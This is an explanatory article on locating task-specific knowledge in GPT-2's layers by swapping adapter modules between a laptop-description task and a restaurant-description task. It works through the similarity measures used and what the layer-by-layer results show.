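# Locating task-specific knowledge in a transformer's layers by swapping modules between tasks

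## What is a module, and why can one task's module stand in for another's?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, processes text through a stack of layers. Training it on a new task changes some of the numbers in those layers, but it isn't obvious afterwards which layers hold what the network has learned. A module swap is one way to find out. The experimenter trains the network on two tasks, replaces the part that one task uses in a given layer with the other task's part, and runs the network again without further training. If the output changes, the exchanged part contributed to it, and the kind of change suggests what it contributed. Localisation is the claim that some knowledge or behaviour depends on particular layers.

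Zhang, Wang and Yang (2022), in *Continual Sequence Generation with Adaptive Compositional Modules*, ran such an experiment on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They swapped small trained networks between a task of describing laptops and one of describing restaurants. The model still produces readable text after the swap because of how a transformer passes information from one layer to the next.

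### Inside a transformer layer

Text enters a transformer as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, called its activation. In the smallest GPT-2, this list has 768 entries and passes through 12 layers (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). The paper reports 117 million parameters (adjustable numbers) for this model, but Hugging Face, which distributes it, lists 124 million, and Zhang and colleagues report 124.45 million.

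A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it computes a weight for every token in view and adds up their contents using those weights. Several such computations, called heads, run side by side. The second part, the feed-forward block, processes each position separately. It multiplies the activation by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by another matrix to return the list to its original length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the difference this way: attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while feed-forward blocks often transform features and retrieve facts.

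Neither part overwrites the activation. A residual connection carries the old value past each part and adds the new result to it. With $h_{\ell-1}$ for the activation that enters layer $\ell$, the layer computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{FF}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

As *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) puts it, a layer "doesn't replace its input but adds to it". Researchers call the running total the residual stream. In the smallest GPT-2, the total after layer 12 is the token's starting value plus 24 contributions, two from each layer.

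The equations leave out normalisation, which rescales an activation to a standard range and keeps training stable. GPT-2 normalises the input of each part and the output of the last layer. Barez and colleagues justify the omission by arguing that, for any fixed input, normalisation is close to a rescaling that neighbouring weights can mostly absorb. *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* gives experimental support for treating normalisation as secondary, reporting that fine-tuning can remove every normalisation layer from every GPT-2 model with only a small increase in loss, 0.03 for the largest. The sum still only approximates what an intact GPT-2 computes. The scaling factor depends on the whole total, so a big change in one contribution also changes the scaling of the others.

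After the last layer, the prediction head turns the final activation into a probability for each token that could come next. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes it as

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)),$$

where LN is the final normalisation, $W_U$ is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one. A layer can affect the output only through what it adds to the running total, either directly at the head or by way of later layers.

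### Fine-tuning and adapters

A language model first learns from a large body of general text. Fine-tuning continues the training on examples of one task and ordinarily adjusts every weight, so each task needs its own copy of the model. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, proposed a cheaper way: freeze the pretrained weights and train only small networks inserted into each layer. These are adapters. AdapterHub's *Adapter Methods*, a page of documentation for the software family that Zhang and colleagues used, gives the formula

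$$h \leftarrow W_{\text{up}} \cdot f(W_{\text{down}} \cdot h) + r.$$

The matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ projects the activation down to a much shorter list, $f$ is a nonlinear function, $W_{\text{up}}$ projects the list back up to full length, and $r$ is a residual connection that adds the adapter's input back in. An adapter is small because it is narrow in the middle, unlike a feed-forward block, which is wide there.

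The reduction factor, the ratio of full width to narrow width, sets its size. Zhang and colleagues used a factor of 16, which gives a narrow width of 768 / 16 = 48. With full width $d$ and narrow width $m$, one adapter network has $2md + d + m$ parameters including its constant terms, here 74,544. The design in Houlsby and colleagues has two such networks per layer, one after attention and one after the feed-forward block, each acting before the layer adds the result to the running total. In the GPT-2 experiment a module is this pair: 149,088 numbers, or about 0.12% of the model. Twelve pairs come to 1,789,056, which matches the 1.79 million trainable parameters that Zhang and colleagues list for one full set. (The match leaves no room for the normalisation weights, which Houlsby and colleagues also retrained for each task, so those seem to have stayed frozen.)

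Adapters are small, but they capture most of what full fine-tuning would. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, Houlsby and colleagues got an average score of 80.0 with adapters in the language model BERT and 80.4 with full fine-tuning. The two writing tasks in GPT-2 are scored with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with human-written reference texts. Adapters scored 49.8 on restaurants and 71.7 on laptops, compared with 48.8 and 73.0 for full fine-tuning. If the adapters had learned little, we could not learn much about the task by swapping them.

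### Why the exchange is possible

For one module to replace another, the two must first have matching input and output sizes. Every adapter in GPT-2 takes in 768 numbers and returns 768, so any of them can replace any other. *Beyond Learning* (2026), which transplants parts between whole models, also begins by selecting structurally compatible modules, and does no tuning after the move. An adapter from layer 2 would fit in layer 11, but there is no reason to expect it to be useful there. Barez and colleagues caution that activations in the middle of a network may be organised very differently from those at its end. A swap therefore keeps the module in the layer it came from.

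The numbers must also represent roughly the same thing for both modules, which they do because the base model is frozen. In a given layer, both tasks' adapters process the output of the same attention and feed-forward weights. Whatever they add then passes through the same later layers and prediction head, none of which training has altered to suit either task. Houlsby and colleagues also initialise each adapter close to the identity function, so that the network at first behaves as if the adapter were absent, and they found that training may fail if the initialisation is too far from the identity. Two adapters for the same layer therefore start from the same behaviour and depart from it during training.

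When two models don't share a base, their layers mostly don't correspond. *NinaXander* (2026) compares two language models from different architecture families and finds that same-numbered layers are hardly more alike than other pairs, with an average similarity of 0.05 against 0.03. For 14 of the 32 layers in one model, the closest match in the other is the first layer, and for another 12 it is the last. Only a converter trained on chosen pairs of layers aligns the two models, with a correlation of 0.901. Model stitching, as *Neural Organ Transplantation (NOT)* (2026) describes it, also uses a trained converter, a linear transformation that joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another. Swapping modules between models with a shared base uses no converter, so there is no extra training that could hide a mismatch.

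Engineers already swap modules in this way. AdapterHub documents language adapters, which a user trains on ordinary text in one language and stacks beneath a task adapter. To apply the task to another language, the user replaces the language adapter and keeps the task adapter, even though the new pair were never trained together. A more recent example uses LoRA, a relative of the adapter that adds a small trainable correction to existing weight matrices. In *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)* (2026), a language-model agent changes its own LoRA adapters in the middle of a task, and on synthetic tasks this works better than keeping a single adapter. These uses exchange a complete set of modules, whereas the experiment on GPT-2 exchanges one layer's module and leaves its neighbours in place.

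### Why a module may still misfit

An adapter in layer 6 learns from activations that the adapters in layers 1 to 5 have already changed, and its effect depends on the adapters above it. Training adjusts all of them together, so one adapter may learn to correct for a quirk of another, which is called co-adaptation. *Breaking Inter-Layer Co-Adaptation by Classifier Anonymization* (2019) describes it as a strong tie between parameters that makes a network vulnerable to small disturbances.

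In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) made the classic measurement, using image recognition. They trained an eight-layer network to sort photographs into 500 classes, froze its first few layers, reset the rest to random values and retrained those on the same 500 classes. Accuracy returned to its original level when they cut the network above layer 1 or 2, but it stayed lower when they cut in the middle, especially above layer 4 or 5. The task had not changed and the frozen layers had already worked well for it, so the loss had to come from separating layers that had learned together.

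The same paper also reports an experiment in which the frozen layers came from a network trained on 500 other classes. Comparing the two experiments separates two causes of the drop in performance. Lost co-adaptation caused most of the drop with three to five transferred layers, while features specific to the other task caused most of it with six or seven.

A module swap is meant to detect only the second cause. But a swap alone measures both at once, so a large change in the output does not by itself show that a module holds much knowledge of its task. It is uncertain how far the image result applies to adapters. Yosinski and colleagues retrained the upper layers, which gave the network a chance to recover, while a swap involves no retraining. But they cut through the whole network, whereas an adapter swap leaves the base model intact and changes about a thousandth of the parameters.

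### Learning tasks one after another

Zhang and colleagues built their modules for continual learning, in which tasks arrive in sequence and the examples from earlier tasks are no longer available. The usual problem is forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites weights that an earlier task used. Giving each task its own adapters and freezing the old ones avoids forgetting completely, but it also prevents one task from benefiting from another. Their method shares adapters between tasks where it can, which brings back the risk of forgetting.

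Their remedy is pseudo-replay, which comes from an earlier system called LAMOL. While the model learns a task, it also learns to generate training examples for that task whenever its input begins with a special marker. Before the next task starts, the model generates imitation examples of the old one, and the experimenters mix these into the new training data. In this work, half of the training batches consisted of such examples.

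On a sequence of five writing tasks that began with restaurants and ended with laptops, the average final score was much lower without pseudo-replay (43.2) than with it (66.1). Without pseudo-replay, the score on the first restaurant task dropped from 51.7 to 25.6, while the score on the laptop task, learned last, dropped only from 71.9 to 71.2.

The swap experiment needs replay for the same reason. After the first task (task A), the model gets a new adapter for task B in one layer only. The adapters in the other eleven layers serve both tasks and keep learning. Without replay, these shared adapters would drift towards task B, and task A's old adapter would no longer work well with them when it was swapped back in. Replay limits this drift, but the old adapter may still fit poorly because the shared adapters have also trained alongside the new one.

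### Swap, ablation, rewinding and probe

A *module swap* takes the module learned for one task, or in one model, and puts it in the same place in another, with no further training. The swap tests what one module contributes there that the other would not. The swapped part can be much bigger than an adapter; *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) swaps whole blocks of layers between a base model and its fine-tuned version.

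*Ablation* tests whether a behaviour depends on a module by removing the module, or setting its output to zero, and measuring what changes. For an adapter, these two variants differ. Removing it restores the frozen layer's original behaviour, as when Houlsby and colleagues removed trained adapters and re-evaluated the model without retraining. Setting its whole output to zero would also delete the frozen attention or feed-forward result that passes through it.

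*Rewinding* resets a module's weights to their values from before or early in training, to test whether what the module has learned since then makes a difference. An adapter starts out close to the identity function, so rewinding it to its initial values is nearly the same as removing it.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property of the text, such as a word's part of speech, from a layer's activations. It doesn't change the network, and it tests whether a layer contains the information, not whether the network uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe can also succeed by reading a correlated property. Their example is word frequency, which correlates with part of speech.

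## How is the effect of a swap on the output measured?

To test whether replacing one adapter moves the model's text away from task B and towards task A, Zhang and colleagues compared word frequencies in the output with those in each task's data. Other researchers score the answers, compare next-word probabilities or count forgotten training examples. These measures can give conflicting results for the same swap, so a ranking of layers depends partly on which measure the experimenter chose.

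### Word-frequency similarity

After the swap, the modified model writes an output for each of task B's inputs. The experimenter counts every word in those outputs and every word in one task's data, which gives two long lists of numbers with one entry per word. Word-frequency similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. With $a_w$ and $b_w$ for the counts of word $w$,

$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b)=\frac{\sum_w a_w b_w}{\sqrt{\sum_w a_w^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_w b_w^2}}.$$

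Counts are never negative, so the score runs from 0 (no word in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions). Doubling every count leaves the score unchanged, so length alone doesn't affect it. Zhang and colleagues multiply the score by 100. They also use the cosine to compare the tasks' own data with each other.

Suppose there are only three words, and the model reproduces task B's proportions perfectly before the swap. The swap then turns a third of the mentions of "restaurant" into "laptop".

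| Text | the | laptop | restaurant | Similarity to A | Similarity to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A's data | 50 | 30 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Task B's data | 50 | 0 | 30 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Output before the swap | 50 | 0 | 30 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Output after the swap | 50 | 10 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

The last entry, for instance, is $(50\cdot 50 + 10\cdot 0 + 20\cdot 30)/(\sqrt{3000}\,\sqrt{3400}) = 3100/3194 \approx 0.97$. Similarity to B falls by 0.03 and similarity to A rises by 0.14. The rise is nearly five times as large as the fall, though both changes come from the same ten words.

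The difference comes from the shape of the cosine. The count lists for A and B are 42.7° apart. The swap turns the output 13.9° away from B and straight towards A, leaving it 28.8° from A. The cosine is almost flat near zero, where it is about $1-\theta^2/2$ with $\theta$ in radians, so the turn lowers the output's cosine with B by only 0.03. The cosine is steeper at 42.7°, so the same turn raises the output's cosine with A by 0.14.

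The GPT-2 experiment has a milder form of the same imbalance. Its unswapped output scored about 95 against the restaurant data and 60 against the laptop data. At those values, a small turn from one task towards the other changes the laptop score about 2.6 times as much as the restaurant score. A small fall in similarity to task B is therefore weak evidence that the swap did little. Converting the scores back to angles makes changes in the two scores comparable. Ranking the layers by one task's score doesn't require this conversion, because a larger angle always means a lower cosine.

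### What word counts miss

The count ignores word order and pools all the outputs, so the score would stay the same if the model gave every restaurant the description of a different restaurant. It also treats "cheap" and "inexpensive" as unrelated words. A wrong sentence may lower the score only slightly, as shown by one output that Zhang and colleagues print from a model they trained on five tasks in a row. The input described a coffee shop called Strada in the city centre, and the model wrote "Strada is a coffee shop serving city centre food". Seven of those nine words also appear in the correct sentence that another model produced.

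Very frequent words dominate the score because each word contributes the product of its two counts. In the example, "the" supplies 2,500 of the 3,100 in the numerator of the final similarity to B, and it is the only reason the two tasks look alike at all. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they dropped such words or how they split the text into words.

An experimenter could leave out function words such as "the" and "of", or shrink large counts by taking their square roots. On the same three-word example these give:

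| Counts used | Similarity to A, before → after | Similarity to B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.74 → 0.88 | 1.00 → 0.97 |
| Square roots | 0.63 → 0.84 | 1.00 → 0.93 |
| Without "the" | 0.00 → 0.45 | 1.00 → 0.89 |

Both remedies make the change easier to detect, but neither removes the imbalance between the two sides, which comes from the cosine itself. Dropping function words also discards information if the tasks differ in style, for example if one uses many more questions or passives. A third option, tf-idf, gives a word less weight the more collections it appears in. If the two tasks are the only collections, a single "laptop" in the restaurant data would put the word in both and reduce its weight to zero, so the weights would have to come from a larger body of text.

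Zhang and colleagues asked whose vocabulary the output resembles, and word-frequency similarity suits that question. Unlike most of the measures below, it shows whether a swap moved the output towards A or away from B, but it can't show whether the model still does the task.

### Task scores

The experimenter compares each output with the right answer for its own input. Accuracy is the share of correct answers. Exact match gives credit only if the whole output agrees with the reference, which suits database queries because a query can be wrong even when most of its words are right. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, a model asked for the team with pick 13 in round 2 left out the condition on the pick. ROUGE is more lenient. Zhang and colleagues average three versions of it, which are based on shared single words, shared pairs of neighbouring words, and the longest sequence of words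 that both texts contain in the same order.

A fall in accuracy means more on a test where guessing scores badly. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, correct for this when they remove a layer, and the same formula works for a swap. With $r$ for the accuracy of random guessing, the task-score drop is

$$1-\frac{\max(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{after}}-r,\,0)}{\max(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{before}}-r,\,0)}.$$

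On questions with four options, the chance accuracy $r$ is 0.25, so a fall in accuracy from 0.75 to 0.50 gives a drop of 0.5. A value of 1 means the model does no better than chance after the swap, and a negative value means its accuracy improved. The formula is meaningless if the model was already at chance before the swap.

A model's answers can change even when its accuracy does not. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared language models with compressed copies that store their weights less precisely. Across six compression schemes and seven tests, accuracy moved by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The flips nearly cancelled because models have lower confidence in their wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes those more often, and some of the new answers are right by luck. Dutta and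 colleagues therefore separate measures of capability, such as accuracy, from measures of distance, such as the share of flips. In a swap experiment, a capability measure is better for testing whether a module is needed for a task, and a distance measure is better for testing whether the module does anything at all.

### Swap-KL

Swap-KL is a distance of this sort, computed from the probabilities at the prediction head. The original and the modified model read the same text, and at each position $t$ the experimenter records the probability that each gives to every possible next word $v$: $p_t(v)$ before the swap and $q_t(v)$ after it. Then

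$$\text{swap-KL}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_v p_t(v)\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}.$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose the original model gives "restaurant" a probability of 0.9 and "laptop" 0.1, and the swap changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.6)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.4)\approx 0.23$. But "restaurant" is still more likely, so a model that always writes the most likely word would write the same text, and word-frequency similarity would not change. Swap-KL can detect a module's contribution even when the text stays the same, and it needs no reference answers.

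Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, applies the measure to whole layers within one model, replacing one layer's weights with those of another. Swapping in the other direction can give a different value, and Garcia keeps the larger of the two. Garcia considers the layers strongly similar if the result is below 0.05, and takes a result of 0.10 or more to mean that they compute meaningfully different functions.

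Such cut-offs may not carry over to another model or another kind of text. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared KL with the share of positions where the most likely next word changes, using 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. Among pairs of copies that clearly differed in this share, KL ranked the two in the wrong order in only 0.2% of cases when they came from one model and read the same text, but in 10.8% when they came from different models and read different texts. This happens because KL is averaged over positions. In worked arithmetic problems, most words are nearly certain and most of the divergence comes from a few positions, so a given average corresponds to fewer changed words than in ordinary prose. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, misranked only 1.3% of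 the pairs across models and texts.

Swap-KL should be reliable for comparing the twelve layers of one GPT-2 on one set of inputs, though Felicio warns that the results need checking before anyone applies them to adapters. It doesn't measure whether a swap makes the output better or worse. Felicio disturbed one model in two ways that gave the same KL, 0.10, and changed nearly the same share of words, but accuracy on arithmetic problems fell by 33.3 points with one and rose by 4.8 with the other.

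### Error on deliberately mislabelled examples

All of these measures leave open what the module had learned. In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) avoid this problem by choosing what the model learns. They gave random wrong labels to 15% of the training examples in a classification task and fine-tuned a 12-layer language model until it had learned nearly all of these labels. No general rule predicts a random label, so the model had to memorise them. They trained a second copy of the model on the correct labels, then moved layers from the second copy into the first.

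Memorisation error is the share of mislabelled examples for which the model no longer gives the false label it was taught. Dankers and Titov scale it so that replacing all 12 layers gives 1.0. If replacing every layer made the model lose 80% of the false labels and replacing one layer made it lose 8%, that layer would score 0.1. They also check the correctly labelled examples, because a swap that makes the model lose both kinds of label has probably just broken the model. Memorisation error is the best of the measures for studying where a network stores particular training examples. Its weakness is that random labels are an unusual kind of knowledge, so the layers that store them may not be the ones that store the vocabulary of laptop descriptions.

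### Why not compare the activations?

It might seem simpler to skip the output and measure how much the swap changes the activations inside the network. The usual tool is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Two networks, or two layers, process the same $n$ texts. Their activations form matrices $X$ and $Y$ with one row per text, and the experimenter subtracts the average of each column. Then

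$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In effect, CKA records how similar each text is to every other text in each network, then checks whether the two patterns agree. As *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) points out, it is itself the cosine of an angle, so it too is flat near 1.

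CKA ignores any rotation of the activations and any change in their overall scale. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this because two separately trained networks may hold the same information in different coordinates. It's a serious drawback for measuring a swap, though, because the frozen layers above the new module depend on the old coordinates. If the new module produced a rotated copy of the old module's activations, CKA would be 1, but those layers could produce something quite different. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme case in which a measure that ignores the order of the output entries would treat two classifiers as equivalent even if each were certain of a different class.

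Experiments confirm that CKA does not always track the output. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared pairs of language models on reasoning problems and found a higher CKA when the two gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906). CKA was also higher between untrained networks (0.864) than between trained ones (0.612). Part of the problem is statistical, because CKA can come close to its maximum when there are few texts relative to the number of activations. Two sets of random activations with GPT-2's width of 768, measured on 100 texts, would score about 0.88.

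*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen and Marconato, 2025) proves that a small KL divergence between two models' outputs does not guarantee that their activations are similar.

A simpler internal measure is the cosine between a layer's input and output activations, and a layer that changes its input little counts as unimportant. Hinostroza and colleagues ranked layers this way in three models on ten datasets, and a layer's rank differed from its rank by lost accuracy in 93.8% of cases. Many of these errors were small, but 53.6% of the cases were substantial misjudgements. Later layers can amplify a slight change. For example, removing one layer that hardly altered its input cut the accuracy of the language model OLMo by 66% on average.

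Measuring the output does not guarantee a better choice of layer to remove than using CKA. In Garcia's test on the language model Qwen3-8B, removing the layer chosen with CKA raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 9.6%. Removing the layer chosen with swap-KL raised it by only 2.5% when Garcia computed swap-KL by exchanging two layers' positions, but by 11.2% when Garcia computed it by replacing one layer with another. CKA is still useful for checking whether two networks organise the same texts in a similar way.

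## What did swapping adapters between two writing tasks show?

In the GPT-2 experiment, swapping the laptop task's adapter into layer 11 moved the restaurant text much further from the restaurant data than swapping it into layer 3 did. But the text became more like the laptop data whichever layer was swapped, even layer 1. Zhang and colleagues report these results in an appendix to their paper, which mainly presents a method for automatically choosing which adapters two tasks should share.

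### The laptop and restaurant data

Both tasks turn a short list of facts into a sentence or two. *Multi-domain Neural Network Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Wen, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) introduced the laptop data (task A) for systems that answer a customer in full sentences. The researchers listed the possible combinations of message type and product attribute, about 13,000 for laptops, and paid online workers to write one sentence for each. The 14 message types include comparing, confirming and saying goodbye, so not all of the sentences are descriptions.

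*Variational Cross-domain Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Tseng, Kreyssig and colleagues, 2018) shows a laptop input with the message type `inform_no_match` and attributes including `type=laptop` and `isforbusinesscomputing=true`. A suitable answer is that no laptop for business computing fits the request.

Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2017) collected the restaurant data (task B) from online workers and described the 50,000 examples in *The E2E Dataset*. They found that the texts had a richer vocabulary and more varied structure than those in earlier collections. The writer also has to choose which of the given facts to mention. In an example from *Lifelong Sequence Generation with Dynamic Module Expansion and Adaptation* (Qin, Chen and Joty, 2023), the input lists a name, venue type, price range, customer rating and nearby place. The text begins "A moderately priced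 pub, named The Vaults, is located near Caf Adriatic."

The two tasks differ in style as well as subject, so a change in word counts could come from either. The restaurant texts use capital letters, but the sentences that Tseng and colleagues and Qin and colleagues print from the laptop collection and its companion sets are all lowercase. Restaurant inputs also put each value in square brackets, as in `name[The Vaults]`, while laptop inputs start with a message type and then list the attributes.

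Wen and colleagues also used a set of restaurant sentences in the same notation as the laptop data. Using that set as task B would have removed most of the differences in style, but Tseng and colleagues counted only 248 distinct inputs in it.

### The procedure for one layer

For a chosen layer $k$, the experiment runs as follows:

1. Train GPT-2 on task A with one adapter module in each of its 12 layers.
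2. Add a new module for task B in layer $k$, leaving the other 11 modules shared.
3. Train on task B, with replay of task A.
4. Generate text from task B's inputs and compare its word counts with each task's data.
5. Put task A's old module back in layer $k$, generate from the same inputs and compare again.

Zhang and colleagues did this for every layer from 1 to 12. The new module has to be in place while the model trains on task B, so the results come from twelve separately trained networks, each with one swap.

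In the documentation for their public code, *Adaptive-Compositional-Modules*, Zhang and colleagues explain how to train and test the full method but not how to run the swap. Some details are therefore uncertain, such as whether task A's old module stayed frozen during replay.

The code follows the training and testing pattern of the earlier replay system, *LAMOL* (Sun, Ho and Lee, 2019). Each LAMOL training example consists of an input, a question that states the task, and the answer. At test time, LAMOL uses greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable token. If the swap experiment kept this setting, a swap could make "laptop" much more probable without the model ever writing it.

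### The similarity scores

Before the swap, the output scored about 95 against the restaurant data and 60 against the laptop data. The swap lowered the restaurant score least in layer 3 and most in layer 11. It raised the laptop score least in layer 5 and most in layer 9. The table lists these four results and the laptop score for layer 1. It also shows each score as an angle, because the cosine is flat near 1 and understates changes in the restaurant score.

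| Layer swapped | Compared with | Score before → after | Change in points | Angle before → after | Change in angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Task B (restaurants) | about 95 → 93.6 | −1.4 | 18.2° → 20.6° | 2.4° further away |
| 11 | Task B (restaurants) | about 95 → 80.3 | −14.7 | 18.2° → 36.6° | 18.4° further away |
| 1 | Task A (laptops) | 59.6 → 72.5 | +12.9 | 53.4° → 43.5° | 9.9° closer |
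| 5 | Task A (laptops) | about 60 → 68.9 | +8.9 | 53.1° → 46.4° | 6.7° closer |
| 9 | Task A (laptops) | about 60 → 76.7 | +16.7 | 53.1° → 39.9° | 13.2° closer |

Rounding in the starting scores matters mainly for layer 3. At a score of 95, half a point corresponds to 0.9°, so the true change there could be from about 1.5° to 3.4°. For layer 11, the same uncertainty is small compared with the change.

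The restaurant score depends strongly on the layer. The loss generally grows with depth, but it is smallest at layer 3 and largest at layer 11 of 12. Measured in degrees, the largest loss is more than seven times the smallest. This variation is the experiment's main evidence for localisation, and Zhang and colleagues relate it to earlier findings about BERT's layers.

The gain in the laptop score varies much less across layers. The largest gain is about twice the smallest, whether measured in points or degrees, and the gain at layer 1 is three quarters of the gain at layer 9. If only the late layers affected how much the text resembled laptop descriptions, swapping the adapter in layer 1 would have had little effect on this score. The gain in similarity to A alone therefore gives much less reason to think that task vocabulary belongs to the late layers.

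Converting to angles also changes which effect looks larger. In points, the greatest gain for laptops (16.7) exceeds the greatest loss for restaurants (14.7), but in degrees the loss is larger (18.4° against 13.2°). No swap brought the output more than about 13.2° closer to the laptop data, so the 18.4° change at layer 11 can't have been a direct turn from restaurant vocabulary toward laptop vocabulary. The model may have lost some restaurant words without replacing them with laptop words, but we can't tell from word counts alone whether that happened or the text was simply damaged.

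Swapping a single adapter in the restaurant model left its output closer to the restaurant data than to the laptop data in all twelve networks. The lowest restaurant score after any swap, 80.3, was still above the highest laptop score, 76.7.

One reason is that the inputs still describe restaurants. In the full text about The Vaults, more than half of the 22 words also occur in the input, including the name, the word "pub" and the customer rating. A model that copies these words stays partly similar to task B even if the swap removes everything the private module learned about restaurants. The restaurant score can therefore underestimate how much of the module's contribution a swap removes.

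### Why the laptop score rises even in early layers

An output can become more similar to A while losing very little similarity to B if the swap adds words without removing any. Suppose the output's list of word counts has a length (the square root of the sum of the squared counts) of 1,000, and the swap adds 140 mentions of "laptop", a word that never appears in the restaurant data. Similarity to B falls only from 95 to 94.1. If the count of "laptop" in A's data is half the length of A's list, similarity to A rises from 60 to 66.4.

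Using angles doesn't fully remove this imbalance. In the example, the output moves 1.6° away from B and 4.7° towards A. This resembles the pattern in the lower layers, where the restaurant score barely fell at layer 3, yet the laptop score rose by at least 8.9 points at every layer. A fall to 80.3, as at layer 11, would require a much larger change in the word counts. Early swaps may mostly add words or alter common ones, while late swaps also replace restaurant vocabulary. Counts for individual words could test this.

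The added words need not be about laptops. Unless the count ignored capitalization, it would treat "The" and "the" as different words. Suppose A's data contain "the" 50 times and "laptop" 30 times, and the restaurant output contains "the" 25 times, "The" 25 times and "restaurant" 30 times. The similarity is 46. If the swap only changes every "The" to "the", the similarity rises to 74, although the output still never mentions a laptop.

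A swap that made the model start its sentences in lower case, or use more of a sales assistant's stock phrases, could raise the laptop score without changing what the text is about. It is unknown whether this happened at layer 1. The early gains would have been easier to interpret if the data for both tasks had used the same notation and letter case.

Another possible explanation is that the shared modules store the laptop vocabulary. They learned to write about laptops during task A, alongside A's old module in layer $k$, and replay kept that ability in use. Putting the old module back in layer 1 may make the activations look more like those of a laptop example, and the shared modules in layers 2 to 12 could then respond with laptop vocabulary. In that case, the module in layer 1 would only signal which task to do.

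This indirect effect would produce a large gain at layer 1 even if layer 1 held no laptop vocabulary. It would also weaken the evidence from the late layers, because layer 12 is still a shared layer above the swap at layer 11. But a late swap has fewer shared layers above it, which leaves less room for the effect. The model also has fewer layers left in which it could restore the restaurant vocabulary, so the loss may be larger after a late swap whatever the module contains.

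### Individual words

Zhang and colleagues also matched individual words typical of the laptop data to layers: "computing" to layer 9, "laptop" to layer 10 and "business" to layer 11.

These words suit the test because the restaurant inputs don't supply them, so when one appears in a description of a pub, it must come from the network's weights. Its appearance is better evidence of a shift towards task A than a change in the overall similarity score, which could come from common words. All three matches are in the upper part of the network, which is consistent with the large loss of restaurant vocabulary at layer 11.

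The exact assignment of words to layers is harder to believe. Wen and colleagues' list of laptop attributes includes `isforbusinesscomputing`, which probably accounts for most uses of both "business" and "computing". Writers would normally put the two words side by side. If a module stored the vocabulary for this attribute, swapping it in should tend to produce both words. Instead, the experiment matches them to layers 9 and 11, and "laptop" to layer 10.

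Greedy decoding could produce such a pattern even if the layers don't divide vocabulary between them. Suppose that swaps in layers 9, 10 and 11 all make "business" more probable, but only the swap in layer 11 makes it the most probable next token. The word would then seem specific to layer 11. Swap-KL would detect the smaller changes in probability caused by the other two swaps.

The three matches come from three different networks, which had their private module in layer 9, 10 or 11 throughout training on task B. The sequence "computing", "laptop", "business" therefore doesn't describe an order of processing inside a single model. It is safer to treat the words as examples of what a late module can affect than to assign each word to a layer.

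### Where vocabulary can go and where it normally goes

Each network has parameters specific to task B in only one layer. In the network for layer 3, the private module can learn whatever helps with restaurants at that depth, and the shared modules have to learn the rest. In the network for layer 11, the private module is much nearer the prediction head. Swapping it has a large effect, which shows that a module at layer 11 can learn much of what distinguishes restaurant text, but training might not put the same knowledge there if every layer had its own restaurant module.

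The private module may not be necessary. Qin and colleagues trained adapters on five description tasks in sequence, including the laptop and restaurant tasks, using either one shared set with replay or a separate full set for each task. Averaged over four task orders, the shared set scored 64.6 on word overlap with the reference texts, and the separate sets scored 63.4. Since the shared set did at least as well, the eleven shared modules in the swap experiment could probably have handled most of both tasks without the private twelfth.

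The shared modules can also identify the task from its input, because the two kinds of input look so different. They could learn to generate text about restaurants after square brackets and about laptops after a message type. How much of the restaurant vocabulary the private module then learns depends on what is easiest to learn with that module at that depth. The restaurant score after a swap measures how much this particular network came to depend on its private module.

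For example, a small effect at layer 3 could have two explanations. A module at that depth may be unable to control word choice, or it may be able to, but word choice may have been easier to learn in the nine shared modules above it. The scores don't show which explanation is correct, and only the first would make layer 3 a poor place to store vocabulary.

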